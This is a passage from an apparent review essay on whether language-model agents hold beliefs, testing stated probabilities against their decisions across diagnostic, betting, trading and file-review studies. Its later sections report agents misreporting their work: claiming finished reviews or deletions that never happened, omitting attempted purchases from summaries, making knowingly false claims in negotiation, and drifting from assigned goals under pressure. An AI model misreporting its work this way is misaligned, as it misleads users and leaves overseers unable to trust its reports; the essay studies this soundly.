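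This training rewarded completing the task, so the result can be explained without an explicit preference for short solutions. The method compares several attempts at one task and strengthens those that earned more than the average. If looking around isn't itself rewarded, it is strengthened only when it happens to lead to success. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, give the example of an agent that has to turn on a red light bulb. The room has no red bulb, but instead of going to find one, the agent keeps trying to focus on a bulb that isn't there. If eight attempts all fail like this and earn nothing, the average is zero and no attempt exceeds it, so training strengthens none of them.

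Ye and colleagues largely reversed the effect by alternating task training with training that rewarded discovery. The alternately trained models completed more tasks than models trained only on tasks, and in failed attempts they repeated an action 24.9% of the time, compared with 63.4%. They also coped better when the researchers moved objects or changed what an action required. Weak exploration therefore seems to result partly from what developers have rewarded, and it should not be treated as a fixed limit on what language models can represent.

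The environment can also keep an agent from gathering information. In *Aegis*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) examined 142 failed agent runs on tasks such as changing flights and managing files. Depending on the model, 27% to 30% of the failures occurred because the agent didn't gather the information it needed. In some of these cases, this was because the agent could see only a small part of the environment at a time. When the researchers made more of the environment visible and changed it in other ways, success rates rose by an average of 6.7% to 12.5% without any change to the models.

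*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) defends the less charitable view that today's agents vary their outputs by chance and don't use what they learn to improve a model of what they have yet to find out. Akke and colleagues' results fit this view fairly well. Qwen3-8B's choice of boxes fits it less well, since the choices followed the probabilities closely once the prompt supplied them. But that task gave the model a complete list of the possibilities, and *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* is about agents that have to work out the possibilities and keep track of them on their own.

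### Checking as a routine

An agent that checks often may have learned to check regardless of what it believes. In Ding and colleagues' file-reading task, a model has to load a data file without knowing how it is formatted, though the file's name gives a hint. The model can test one feature of the format at a time or run its code straight away and see whether it works. When a failed run is penalized much less than a test, it is often better to run the code first. Qwen3-8B never ran the code first, before or after ordinary reinforcement learning, whatever the penalties. Someone who watched it only when the penalty for testing was small might have taken it for a careful agent that knew the limits of its information. As with the boxes, it started to adapt to the penalties when the researchers gave it explicit probabilities.

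Training can also make an agent search in response to an irrelevant cue. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents on examples that contained a cue associated with web searches, then gave them maths problems for which searching was useless. In one comparison, the agent searched on 23.4% of the problems when the cue was present and 1.7% when it was absent. These searches resemble the pecking of Heyes and Dickinson's pigeon, because a signal triggers both, whether or not they achieve anything. Rewarding agents for using tools only where necessary removed the effect.

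Agents also call tools that can't give them relevant information. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) reports that leading models called a tool 19.8% of the time when every available tool was irrelevant to the question. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the model to use fewer tools also reduced its calls on hard tasks, where it needed them.

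Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, tested whether agents stop searching when their searches return nothing useful. The agents had up to eight actions to answer a question, and in some runs the search tool returned only irrelevant passages. When asked, the agents called 97% to 100% of these results useless. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and answered only one on its own. When the harness forced it to answer, it was right on 114.

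The original prompt left out the limit on actions and the rule that giving no answer counted as wrong, so it might have been reasonable to keep trying. But when the researchers added both, the smaller models mostly waited until their last action to answer. When they had 16 actions instead of eight, they waited until the sixteenth, so they stopped because of the deadline rather than because they kept getting useless results.

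Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B did better when Zhang and colleagues gave them a backup search tool. If the main tool failed from the start, both models switched after the first useless result. So their judgment that a result was useless could guide their actions when they had another tool to try. But they may just have been following a simple rule to try the next tool when one fails, because none of the agents became more likely to switch as useless results accumulated.

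A version of the problem with the doors would test for such rules more directly. A file is in one of two archives, and the agent can open only one of them, but it can first pay to see the index. The experimenter never states the probability that each archive has the file, so the agent has to learn it from past jobs. She varies how lopsided that record is, how much the index costs and how much the file is worth. In some trials, the index covers only files from another year. An agent with a fixed routine will pay to see the index every time, even when it is for the wrong year. An agent that represents its uncertainty and weighs it against the cost should pay when the record is 60 to 40, open the likelier archive without checking when it is 99 to 1, and not pay for an index for the wrong year.

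## Testing stated probabilities against decisions

An ape that bends down to look into a tube is probably unsure where the food is, but an experimenter can't ask it how unsure. She can ask a language model how likely it is that a file is in the left-hand archive, then start a new conversation and ask it to choose which archive to open. By repeating this for hundreds of files, she can check whether the model chooses the left-hand archive more often when it has given that archive a higher probability.

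When an agent's words and actions suggest the same belief, each supports the other as evidence. Animals can't give this kind of evidence because they act but don't state what they believe. A chatbot may offer only conflicting assertions, as Smith and colleagues found. If it also makes a decision that depends on a probability it has stated, an observer can check the statement against the decision.

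### Four standards for belief in a model

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards that a representation inside a language model should meet to count as a belief. A representation can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: on questions where the model ought to know the answer, what researchers decode from the representation is mostly true.
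- Coherence: the decoded beliefs fit together. If the model takes "Paris is in France" to be true, it should take "Paris is not in France" to be false, and rewording a sentence shouldn't change the result.
- Uniformity: the same way of decoding works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model uses the representation to produce its output, in the way a believer would use a belief.

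A probe can easily be accurate for the wrong reasons. Other researchers had trained probes to classify sentences as true or false from a model's activations, with over 80% accuracy on common facts. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently detected something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences. Coherence has a similar weakness, because a representation of what most Westerners believe would also be fairly coherent.

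The standard of use connects a belief to action. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, a model offered an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain picks the umbrella. Researchers then alter its activations so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now picks the newspaper, it was probably using that representation to choose.

Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could establish use from behaviour alone. With people, an experimenter can offer payments that reward honest answers. If a woman announces probability *x* for an event, the experimenter pays her 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if it happens and 1 − *x*² dollars if it doesn't. Suppose her real probability is 0.7. Announcing 0.7 earns her 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 79 cents on average, while announcing 0.9 earns her 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.19 = 75 cents. Her average earnings are highest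 when she announces her real probability. A language model can't receive the money and may not want it, so Herrmann and Levinstein recommended looking for beliefs inside the model.

### What a decision can reveal

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, devised a test of whether a model uses the probabilities it states when it makes decisions. The test makes no assumption about how much the model values money or anything else. Herrmann and Levinstein's standard of use applies instead to representations inside the model.

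The researchers give the model a description of a patient and ask for the probability *p* that the patient has a certain disease. In a separate conversation, they give it the same description and ask for a decision *a*. They keep the conversations apart because stating a probability can influence a later decision, a known problem in experiments with people. The researchers also know whether the patient has the disease (θ = 1) or not (θ = 0).

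If the stated probability is the one behind the decision, it should contain everything about the disease that the decision reveals:

P(θ = 1 | *p*, *a*) = P(θ = 1 | *p*)

Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a disease, and 30 of them have it. The model diagnoses the disease in 40 patients and rules it out in the other 60. If 12 of the 40 and 18 of the 60 are ill, the rate is 30% in both groups, and the decisions add no information about who is ill beyond the stated probability. Yamin and colleagues call this condition sufficiency. But if 20 of the 40 and 10 of the 60 are ill, the model has used information about who is more likely to be ill that it left out of its stated probability.

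A model can meet the sufficiency condition and still state inaccurate probabilities. Suppose only 10% of the patients it gives a 30% chance of being ill are ill. Its probabilities are too high, but they are sufficient as long as the illness rate among these patients is 10% for each decision it makes. A model could even meet the condition by stating random numbers and deciding at random, since its decisions would then carry no information about who is ill.

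Yamin and colleagues therefore add a condition called monotonicity, which requires that the model's choices shift in order as the stated probability rises. For any two stated probabilities *p* < *p*′,

Σₐ qₐ(*p*) dₐ ≤ Σₐ qₐ(*p*′) dₐ

Here qₐ(*p*) is how often the model takes action *a* when it states probability *p*, and dₐ is how much more valuable that action is if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy. Suppose d is 1 for diagnosing the disease, 0 for ruling it out and 0.5 for declining to decide. When the model states 10%, it diagnoses 10% of patients, declines to decide on 20% and rules out the disease in 70%, so the sum is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.2. When it states 50%, the shares are 40%, 40% and 20%, and the sum rises, as it should, to 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6.

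The researchers don't need to know how much weight the model gives to missing a disease, because their method looks for any values of d that make the sum rise. But they require the value of an action to depend only on the action and on whether the patient is ill. Otherwise, an observer could explain any set of diagnoses by saying that the model wanted to diagnose exactly those patients, as in Bennett's libertine procedure.

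When both conditions hold, the model behaves like some roughly rational decision maker who believes the stated probabilities. Yamin and colleagues think this is closer to failing to refute the model's reports than to proving them. A model that always stated half its real probability could pass, because the halved figures keep the same information and rank the patients in the same order.

### Diagnosing patients

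Yamin and colleagues used four diagnostic tasks. Two involved diagnosing heart disease or diabetes from the records of real patients. The other two used artificial cases of fever and of crying in children, generated from probability models built by a specialist. The researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, Llama 4 Scout, and GPT-5 with minimal and high reasoning, using 200 cases per task and asking about each case five times.

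The stated probabilities failed the sufficiency condition in all 16 combinations of model and task. To find out how badly they failed, the researchers predicted who was ill from the stated probability alone, and then from the stated probability together with the decision. This table shows how much the decision reduced the squared error of the predictions:

| Model | Heart disease | Crying | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
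|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | 30.1% | 15.2% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. That is a fair conclusion for the fever and diabetes tasks, but in the heart disease task every model's decisions contained a good deal of information missing from its stated probabilities.

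A decision could add information to a stated probability even if one belief lay behind both. A model generates its answers partly at random, so the probability it states may be a noisy report of the belief that also guides its decision. Similarly, if two imprecise thermometers hang in the same room, reading the second improves an estimate of the temperature even though both measure the same air. The added information therefore doesn't have to mean that the model was hiding what it knew or that its words had little to do with its decisions.

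The models did better on monotonicity. In nine of the 16 combinations, their choices clearly shifted in order as the stated probability rose. In six, the results were consistent with this but too weak to establish it. Only Llama 4 Scout on the fever task clearly violated monotonicity, though only by a small margin.

The researchers also checked whether the stated probabilities were consistent with one another. Suppose a model gives a 50% probability that a patient exercises, a 10% probability of disease if the patient does, and a 20% probability if not. Its overall probability of disease for that patient should then be 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%. All the models typically departed from this rule much more than a standard statistical method trained on the true rates did, and none was consistently the best. So a model's decisions can follow its stated probabilities fairly well even when those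 probabilities are inconsistent. In Herrmann and Levinstein's terms, it can do better on use than on coherence. The same is often true of people, which is a reason not to require perfect coherence for belief.

### One number behind sixteen answers

If any single answer is a noisy sign of what a model believes, it makes sense to combine many answers. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, do this by estimating a latent belief, a degree of belief inferred statistically from many outputs and not read off any single one. (Wilder also worked on the study with Yamin.)

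They chose three quite different subjects and 500 cases in each:

- Kidney disease. The model reads a patient's profile, such as that of a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure, and decides whether to recommend screening.
- Werewolf, a party game in which most players try to find out who among them is secretly a werewolf. The model reads the transcript of a game and decides whether to vote against a particular player.
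- Social science. The model reads about a survey experiment with two conditions, A and B, and makes decisions that depend on which one produced the higher average response.

Each case had 16 outputs, requested in separate prompts. One was a numerical probability, and two were judgments of probability on a five-point scale. The other 13 were yes-or-no decisions, most of them with stated costs, odds or thresholds.

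Smolin and Wilder suppose that a single number *z* between 0 and 1, the latent belief, lies behind all 16 answers. The probability the model states varies randomly around *z*. The chance that it says yes to a given decision depends on *z* as follows:

logit P(yes | *z*) = α + β logit(*z*), where logit(*z*) = ln[*z* / (1 − *z*)] and β > 0

Because β is positive, a higher degree of belief always makes "yes" more likely. Each decision has its own α and β. If α is 2.77 and β is 2, the probability of "yes" is about 16% when *z* is 10%, 50% when *z* is 20%, and about 75% when *z* is 30%. A larger β would make the change around 20% more abrupt.

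The researchers estimated these quantities from some of the cases. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the model's answers to some of the prompts and predicted its answers to the rest. If the answers were only weakly related, no single number could predict them well.

### Three versions of the same choice

Most of the decisions came in matched sets of three, which present the same choice in different words. Here is one set for a patient who may have kidney disease:

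- Threshold: screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 33.3%.
- Bet: gain 2 points if the patient has the disease and lose 1 point if not.
- Costs: failing to screen a patient who has the disease is twice as bad as screening one who doesn't.

If *p* is the probability of disease, the bet is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 points on average, which is positive when *p* is above 1/3. In the version with costs, the expected cost is 1 − *p* for screening and 2*p* for not screening. Screening has the lower expected cost when 2*p* > 1 − *p*, which is also when *p* is above 1/3.

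A model that puts the probability at 40% should accept the bet, which is worth 0.2 points, and screen the patient, since the expected loss is 0.6 with screening and 0.8 without it. At 25%, it should decline the bet and not screen. If it screens at 40% but declines the bet, it may be averse to betting. That could reflect what it wants rather than what it believes, because the calculation assumes that the decision maker is indifferent to risk.

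Other sets used odds of 4, 9 and 19 to 1, which correspond to thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%. Switching sets changes the stakes but not the evidence about the patient, as in the umbrella test for separating belief from desire. Here, though, the experimenter tells the model what to value, so a correct response shows that the model can combine its estimate with a goal, but not that it has the goal.

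### How well a latent belief predicts

Smolin and Wilder could predict the strongest models' decisions quite well from their probability judgments, and vice versa. Their predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. The weakest of the nine models had much lower scores, and predictability generally rose with a model's overall ability.

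The researchers also fitted the statistical model to two subjects and two of the three wordings, then used it to predict answers to questions with the remaining subject and wording. The predictions were still accurate for the strongest language models but much worse for the weaker ones. The result for the strongest models is impressive because a formula fitted to medical decisions and Werewolf games also predicted decisions about survey experiments. This resembles Bennett's point that one belief should explain behaviour in situations that have little else in common.

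Adding a second latent number didn't noticeably improve the predictions. If the models' answers had depended on both a degree of belief and, say, a separate tendency to recommend screening for certain patients, a second number should have helped.

A single stated probability contained most of the information in the latent belief. Smolin and Wilder compared how well that one answer and all the other answers together predicted a model's decisions. For the best models, the single answer achieved over 90% of the others' improvement over guessing. For example, if one answer ranks 87% of pairs correctly and the others together rank 90% correctly, the share is (0.87 − 0.5) / (0.90 − 0.5) = 93%. So asking such a model for one probability predicts its decisions in these tasks nearly as well as asking it many questions.

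The latent belief also helps to explain Yamin and colleagues' result. For the strongest models, decisions contained little information about the true answer beyond what was in the latent belief. We would expect this if stated probabilities failed the sufficiency test mainly because they were noisy reports of that belief. But the researchers had estimated the latent belief from those same decisions, which made this result more likely.

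A model can make predictable decisions without following its instructions. Smolin and Wilder calculated the degree of belief at which each model switched from no to yes, and compared it with the threshold in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model they tested, came closest to the prompted thresholds. Weaker models were further off, and often needed a higher degree of belief to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision that was worded differently. Smolin and Wilder suggest that these models may have degrees of belief that they don't hold as probabilities. Similarly, a cook may reliably tell which of two pans is hotter but be bad at guessing their temperatures in degrees.

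The prompts may have made it easier for the model's decisions to match its stated probabilities. They required the model to write out its reasoning before every answer, so when a prompt contained a threshold of 33.3%, the model could write down an estimate and compare the two figures. Its decision would then be partly another report of a probability. This is less likely when the question was simply whether to screen a patient, with no number given.

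### The same case, reasoned through twice

Smolin and Wilder also tested how much the latent belief varies between instances of one model. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times without committing to a number, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning.

About half the variation in a model's answers to the same case was between answers that followed different reasoning. For example, one instance of a model might reason that a player in Werewolf was suspicious and give answers around 60%, while another instance with the same transcript reasoned differently and gave answers around 40%. The figure is a share of the variation, so it doesn't measure how far apart the answers usually were. There were also only 30 cases for each subject.

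In a further experiment, the researchers asked all 16 questions after each piece of reasoning. They could usually predict an instance's decisions better from its own probability judgments than from those of an instance that had reasoned differently, though the other instance's judgments still helped. Instances of a model seem to share much of what they believe about a case but also to differ because of what they happened to write. Asking what the model believes may therefore give a less accurate answer than asking what the instance making the decision believes.

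### Betting against stated confidence

In an earlier study, *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) found much less agreement. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 366 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. They then gave each model the site's own probability as a market price and had the model bet up to $100 on yes or no.

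If a model gives an event a 30% chance and the market gives it 45%, the model should bet on no. The researchers measured the models' confidence both by asking for a probability and from the probabilities the models gave to the tokens for true and false. By either measure, no model bet more than 79% of the time on the side its confidence favoured, and several, including the GPT models, usually bet against it.

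The models' bets didn't match their stated confidence, but not simply because the models misunderstood betting. When Pal and colleagues offered them a bet on a fair coin at a price that was clearly too high or too low, every model except Gemma 2 9B always bet on the right side. The models also mostly chose the same side of a Metaculus question when the researchers changed how the models were to value money.

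Random error can't fully explain this. If a model's estimate varied between conversations, it would sometimes fall on the other side of the market price, and the model would bet the wrong way. But unbiased error would lower agreement only to about half. The prompt may have introduced a bias, because the betting prompt that the researchers print in full contains a single example, a bet on yes, and some models may have tended to copy it. The models also learned the market price only when they had to bet. That could have changed their beliefs, although a model that moved its estimate only part of the way towards the market price should still bet on the same side.

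Pal and colleagues found better agreement in two other experiments. In one, models could answer a trivia question or use a search tool described to them as reliable. They generally searched more when their confidence was low, but for some models there was almost no connection. In the other, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were much more likely to stick to answers they were confident about. The Gemini models were less consistent, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model.

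Across all these experiments, models' calibration was only weakly connected with their consistency, meaning whether they acted on their confidence. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 70% of the things it calls 70% likely turn out to be true. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar gap between confidence and action when wrong answers carry a penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 9, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure. The models' stated confidence was often informative enough to support such a rule, but they mostly kept answering, even when the penalties were high.

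Differences between the models probably explain part of the gap between these findings and Smolin and Wilder's. Pal and colleagues tested models older than GPT-5.6 Terra, and Smolin and Wilder also found plenty of inconsistency in weaker models. The two studies also count different things as agreement. Suppose a model accepts a 2-to-1 bet only when its degree of belief is above 50%. Using their method, Smolin and Wilder would learn this threshold and predict the model's bets well. Pal and colleagues would count the model as acting against its confidence whenever it declined the bet at 40%.

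Pal and colleagues offer two explanations for a mismatch between a model's measured confidence and its actions. The usual ways of measuring confidence may miss the state that guides the model's actions, or the model may have no fixed degree of confidence at all. They think both are partly true. Their measures of confidence gave different consistency scores, so the measures can't all be capturing the same state perfectly. A mismatch can also have other causes, such as the model role-playing when it answers.

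Agreement between confidence and decisions can also be misleading. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, let models decline to answer, and argues that the confidence they report reflects how committed they are to an answer more than how likely it is to be right. If so, a model's confidence could match its willingness to answer because both depend on that commitment. An observer would also need to know whether the confidence changes with the evidence, as a belief should.

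### Decisions without consequences

Nearly all the decisions in these studies are single answers to prompts. In Smolin and Wilder's experiment, no patient is screened when the model recommends it, and the model gets no feedback on whether the patient was ill. The model reads transcripts of Werewolf but doesn't play. Pal and colleagues' search tool comes closer to an action, but their experiment ends when the model outputs a search request. Smolin and Wilder say that testing whether belief predicts behaviour beyond such single decisions is an important next step.

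These studies therefore provide good evidence for only some of the features that make actions evidence of belief. They show that one estimate can guide decisions in varied situations and combine with different stated goals. They don't test whether a model revises the estimate when its own actions produce new evidence, or whether it can use the estimate for tasks more varied than choosing between two or three options.

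A test with an agent could use the broken sales report. The experimenter pauses the agent after it has found that the data file has a new name, and makes copies of the session. She asks some copies how likely it is that the reporting script still contains the old name, and lets the others carry on. If the first group puts the probability at 90%, the others should open the script first. She can then change the evidence, for instance by adding a note that a colleague updated the script yesterday, and see whether the stated probability falls and the copies that carry on look somewhere else first. The copies all come from one session because, as Smolin and Wilder found, instances that have reasoned differently may not believe the same thing.

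### What successful prediction shows

For an interpretationist, results like Smolin and Wilder's are more than indirect evidence. On this view, having a belief is just behaving in ways that can be predicted well by attributing that belief, so a strong model that passes these tests has a degree of belief about whether the patient has kidney disease. Its beliefs might still be limited to situations like those in the tests. It is also unclear how accurate the predictions have to be, so an interpretationist may have no definite answer about whether the weaker models have such beliefs.

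A simple risk calculator is a problem for this view. A hospital could write a short program that computes a patient's risk from age, weight and blood pressure, reports the figure and recommends screening above a given threshold. Its recommendations would be almost perfectly consistent with the risks it reported, but few people would say it believed anything about the patient. Dennett could reply that attributing beliefs to the program adds nothing, because anyone with the formula can already predict everything it does. Nobody has such a short formula for GPT-5.6 Terra. A description in terms of belief covers its decisions about patients, Werewolf players and survey experiments, so the description is more useful than it would be for the calculator.

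Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could agree with all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs. A representationalist could say that the latent belief exists only in the researchers' statistics. The model might produce its consistent answers through many separate mechanisms, like the animal Bennett imagined. Herrmann and Levinstein cite weak evidence for this picture. The internal signal for truth seems to differ between sentences that affirm something and closely related sentences that deny it.

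Researchers could test whether one state lies behind the stated probability, the bet and the screening decision by looking for an internal signal that rises and falls with the latent belief, then altering it mid-case. If all three changed together, the sceptic would find it much harder to deny that they share a source. If only the stated probability changed, the signal would be part of how the model talks about the patient, not how it decides.

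## When an agent's words and actions disagree

When a language-model agent says one thing and does another, people conclude that it has no beliefs on the matter much more readily than they would for a person. Suppose a shopkeeper says she trusts her new assistant but counts the till every evening after he goes home. She may be lying to be kind, or she may trust him and count the till out of habit, but nobody would conclude that she has no beliefs about him.

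Tests that compare a stated probability with a single decision can't show whether an agent's words still match its actions after many steps. Researchers have studied this for agents' stated expectations and goals, and for their reports of finished work.

### Expectations in the Trust Game

In the Trust Game, a standard experiment in economics, one player receives $10 and decides how much of it to send to a second player. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player decides how much to return.

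Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, had three models play the first player in character, as 50 invented people who differed in age, education, politics and personality. They also asked each model how these traits would affect trust or the amount sent. They then compared the order the model expected with the order in its play, using a rank correlation:

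ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

Here n is the number of groups and d is the difference between a group's predicted and actual rank. A perfect match gives ρ = 1. Suppose a model predicts that very conscientious people will send the most, average people less and careless people the least. If average people send the most and very conscientious people come second, the differences are 1, 1 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

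The median correlation across nine traits ranged from 0 to 0.83, depending on the model and how the researchers asked. Explaining the game before asking didn't reliably help. When the models predicted dollar amounts, they also exaggerated how much personality would matter, overstating openness's share of the variation in the amounts by more than 50 percentage points.

The correlations are crude because most traits divide 50 people into only a few groups. With two groups, such as citizens and non-citizens, ρ can only be 1 or −1. The stated expectations were also about kinds of people, while each decision was about one character. A novelist who thinks old people are generous can still write a stingy old man, although over many characters the old ones should be more generous on average.

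Mannekote and colleagues then put each model's stated expectations in its prompt before it played. The correlation between expectations and play rose from 0.50 to 0.80 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.40 to 1.00 for Llama 3.1 8B, but fell from 0.40 to zero for Gemma 2 27B. So the Llama models could play in line with their expectations, but often didn't unless the expectations were in the prompt. When the researchers supplied slightly altered expectations instead, all three models' play matched them poorly.

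The models also forecast what a single character would send in each of six rounds against a partner who always returned the same amount. Their forecasts were mostly worse for later rounds. All three models date from 2024 and answer without extended reasoning. Mannekote and colleagues think reasoning models might do better.

### Stated goals and drift

Agents' words matched their actions more closely on the question of what goal they were pursuing. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's assigned goal was to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, but it first had to maximise profits until the fund reached $5 billion, which took between 2 and 64 simulated quarters. It then had ten quarters to return to its assigned goal, and in some runs it received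 emails and news articles urging it to keep pursuing profit.

The researchers measured drift by comparing the agent's purchases with those of an agent that had pursued low emissions from the start. If the comparison agent put 80% of its budget into low-emission stocks and the tested agent put in 60%, the drift was 0.2. They also measured how much high-emission stock the agent failed to sell.

At the end, the researchers asked each agent to state the goal it was generally following. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never stated a drifted goal in 240 runs, and its purchases never drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted most, and under pressure it usually stated a goal that differed from the assigned one. The match between stated goals and behavior wasn't perfect. In the longest runs without the emails, Claude 3.5 Haiku drifted less than GPT-4o by both measures, but GPT-4o stated a drifted goal less often.

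The agents answered with the whole record of their trading in the context window. An agent that had been buying oil stocks for years could have inferred its goal from that record, as anyone else reading it could. To find out whether it did, an experimenter could give the record to a different model and ask what goal the trader was following. If that model's answers fit the trades as well as the agent's do, the agent's report provides no evidence about its desires beyond what the trades provide.

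Another experiment suggests that the record itself may cause drift. Arike and colleagues replaced everything the agent had said and done in the profit phase with meaningless strings. The more strings there were, the worse the agent later pursued its assigned goal. They consider this only suggestive evidence that agents drift by continuing patterns in their context. If agents do drift this way, an agent's trades and stated goal could agree because both continue the same pattern, even if the agent has no stable desire.

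In one transcript from the study, the agent tried to divide its $21.3 million budget equally among two renewable-energy companies and two large carbon emitters. The orders for the emitters failed because their stocks weren't available. In its closing summary, the agent said the renewable purchases kept to the fund's low-emission focus, but it didn't mention that it had tried to buy stock in the emitters.

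### Claims that the work is done

Agents often report that they have finished a task when they haven't. In *AgentDecept* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro was asked to clean up an email account. It used up its quota of queries, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studied agents that signal completion on AppWorld, a set of tasks with everyday apps, and found that 75.8% of their failures involved a false claim to have finished. These agents signal completion with a database entry, so the mismatch is between two tool calls.

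Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, measured how often an agent's words and actions disagree when nothing stops it from doing the work. They asked 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a billing service or a set of mathematical proofs, and to report how they had done so. All the files fitted in the model's context window. A file counted as opened if the agent had read at least one line that appeared in no other file.

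In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. In 52.8% of those runs it claimed that its review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap, so 80.4% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. The files contained planted defects. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%.

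Smyth and colleagues compare the agent's report only with the record of tool calls, so they don't have to judge the agent's intentions. A report could contradict the record because the agent wants to mislead, didn't check, or misunderstood the task. Several other studies from 2026 help distinguish these explanations.

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) examines false claims in emails that trading agents sent. An agent may have had no tool to check the claim, had one and not used it, or checked and made a false claim anyway. Carelessness would explain false claims that an agent never checked, but 44.1% of claims made right after a relevant check were also false, compared with 29.1% of other claims. Agents may check harder claims more often, so this doesn't show that checking makes them less accurate.

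Judges also rarely found an intention to deceive in the agents' written reasoning. The study's main judge found it for none of 131 false claims, and two other judges found it for 4 of 127 and 5 of 105. This is weak evidence that the agents did not intend to deceive, since a model's written reasoning can leave out what produced its output.

In *Trilemma* (2026), by contrast, agents representing different people had to agree on who would do which job, and 41 of them made false claims. Of these, 20 had first acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false. Agents often then found arguments for dismissing the doubt. One noted that calling its client strong for a job would contradict the evidence, and later concluded that saying so was "not a lie". Motive also affected how agents treated an appointment at four o'clock. Some used it as an excuse, but agents with no motive to do so treated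 it as movable.

Agents often misunderstand their situation in long programming jobs. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents repeatedly extended their own code. They reported the step complete and mentioned no problem in 52% of the steps they failed and 73% of the steps they passed. If half of all steps pass, such a report raises the probability of success only from 50% to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.52) = 58%. In some of the failed steps, the agent had tested its work but had based the tests on the same misreading of the instructions as the code, so the tests passed and the agent was sincere but wrong when it reported success. In many other failures, the agent had seen evidence of the defect and explained it away or stopped anyway.

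Agents often leave out things they could easily have reported. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents 4,799 questions about the state of the work, and the agents answered 93.6% of them. Readers who had only the agents' reports could answer 52.0%, while readers who had the full record answered 92.7%. So the agents may have worked out the answers from the record when asked, without having used that information when they wrote their reports.

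Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may reward the appearance of finished work. If the process that scores an agent's output can't distinguish a completed review from a confident summary, it will reinforce confident summaries. Claiming completeness could then be a habit, like an overtrained rat's lever pressing. This explanation fits well with the finding that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If the agents had been reporting what they believed they had read, those that had read so little should have made the claim much less often.

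### Telling the explanations apart

Suppose an agent has opened 28 of 40 files and reports that it has reviewed them all. If it isn't mistaken about what it has opened, its report has at least five possible explanations. An experimenter could distinguish between them by copying the session and changing one thing at a time.

| Explanation | What the experimenter changes | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
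| It is lying | She makes admitting a gap pay better than claiming completeness | It admits the gap and names the 12 files |
| It is playing a role, such as a confident consultant | She removes the role but keeps the record | It stops making the claim |
| It knows about the gap but handles long jobs badly | She supplies a running list of unopened files | It reads them or reports them |
| It partly believes the review is complete | She makes each of these changes in several new sessions | It keeps making the claim in some situations and acting against it in others, in a stable pattern |
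| It has no belief about the matter | She makes trivial changes of wording | Its claims and later actions vary, and neither predicts the other |

An agent might admit a gap just because the prompt now favours admissions, so its next action is safer evidence. After the agent reports, the experimenter could tell it that a serious bug remains in one of the 40 files and that it has time to open only one. An agent that picks at random will choose an unopened file 30% of the time. One that does so 95% of the time is using the information that it hasn't read those files, whatever it reported.

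That result would be evidence for a belief, because to lie about the review, the agent must believe it is incomplete and want the user to think otherwise. Playing a role can also leave the underlying beliefs intact. An actor who shouts that the theatre is on fire doesn't run for the exit, because he believes there is no fire.

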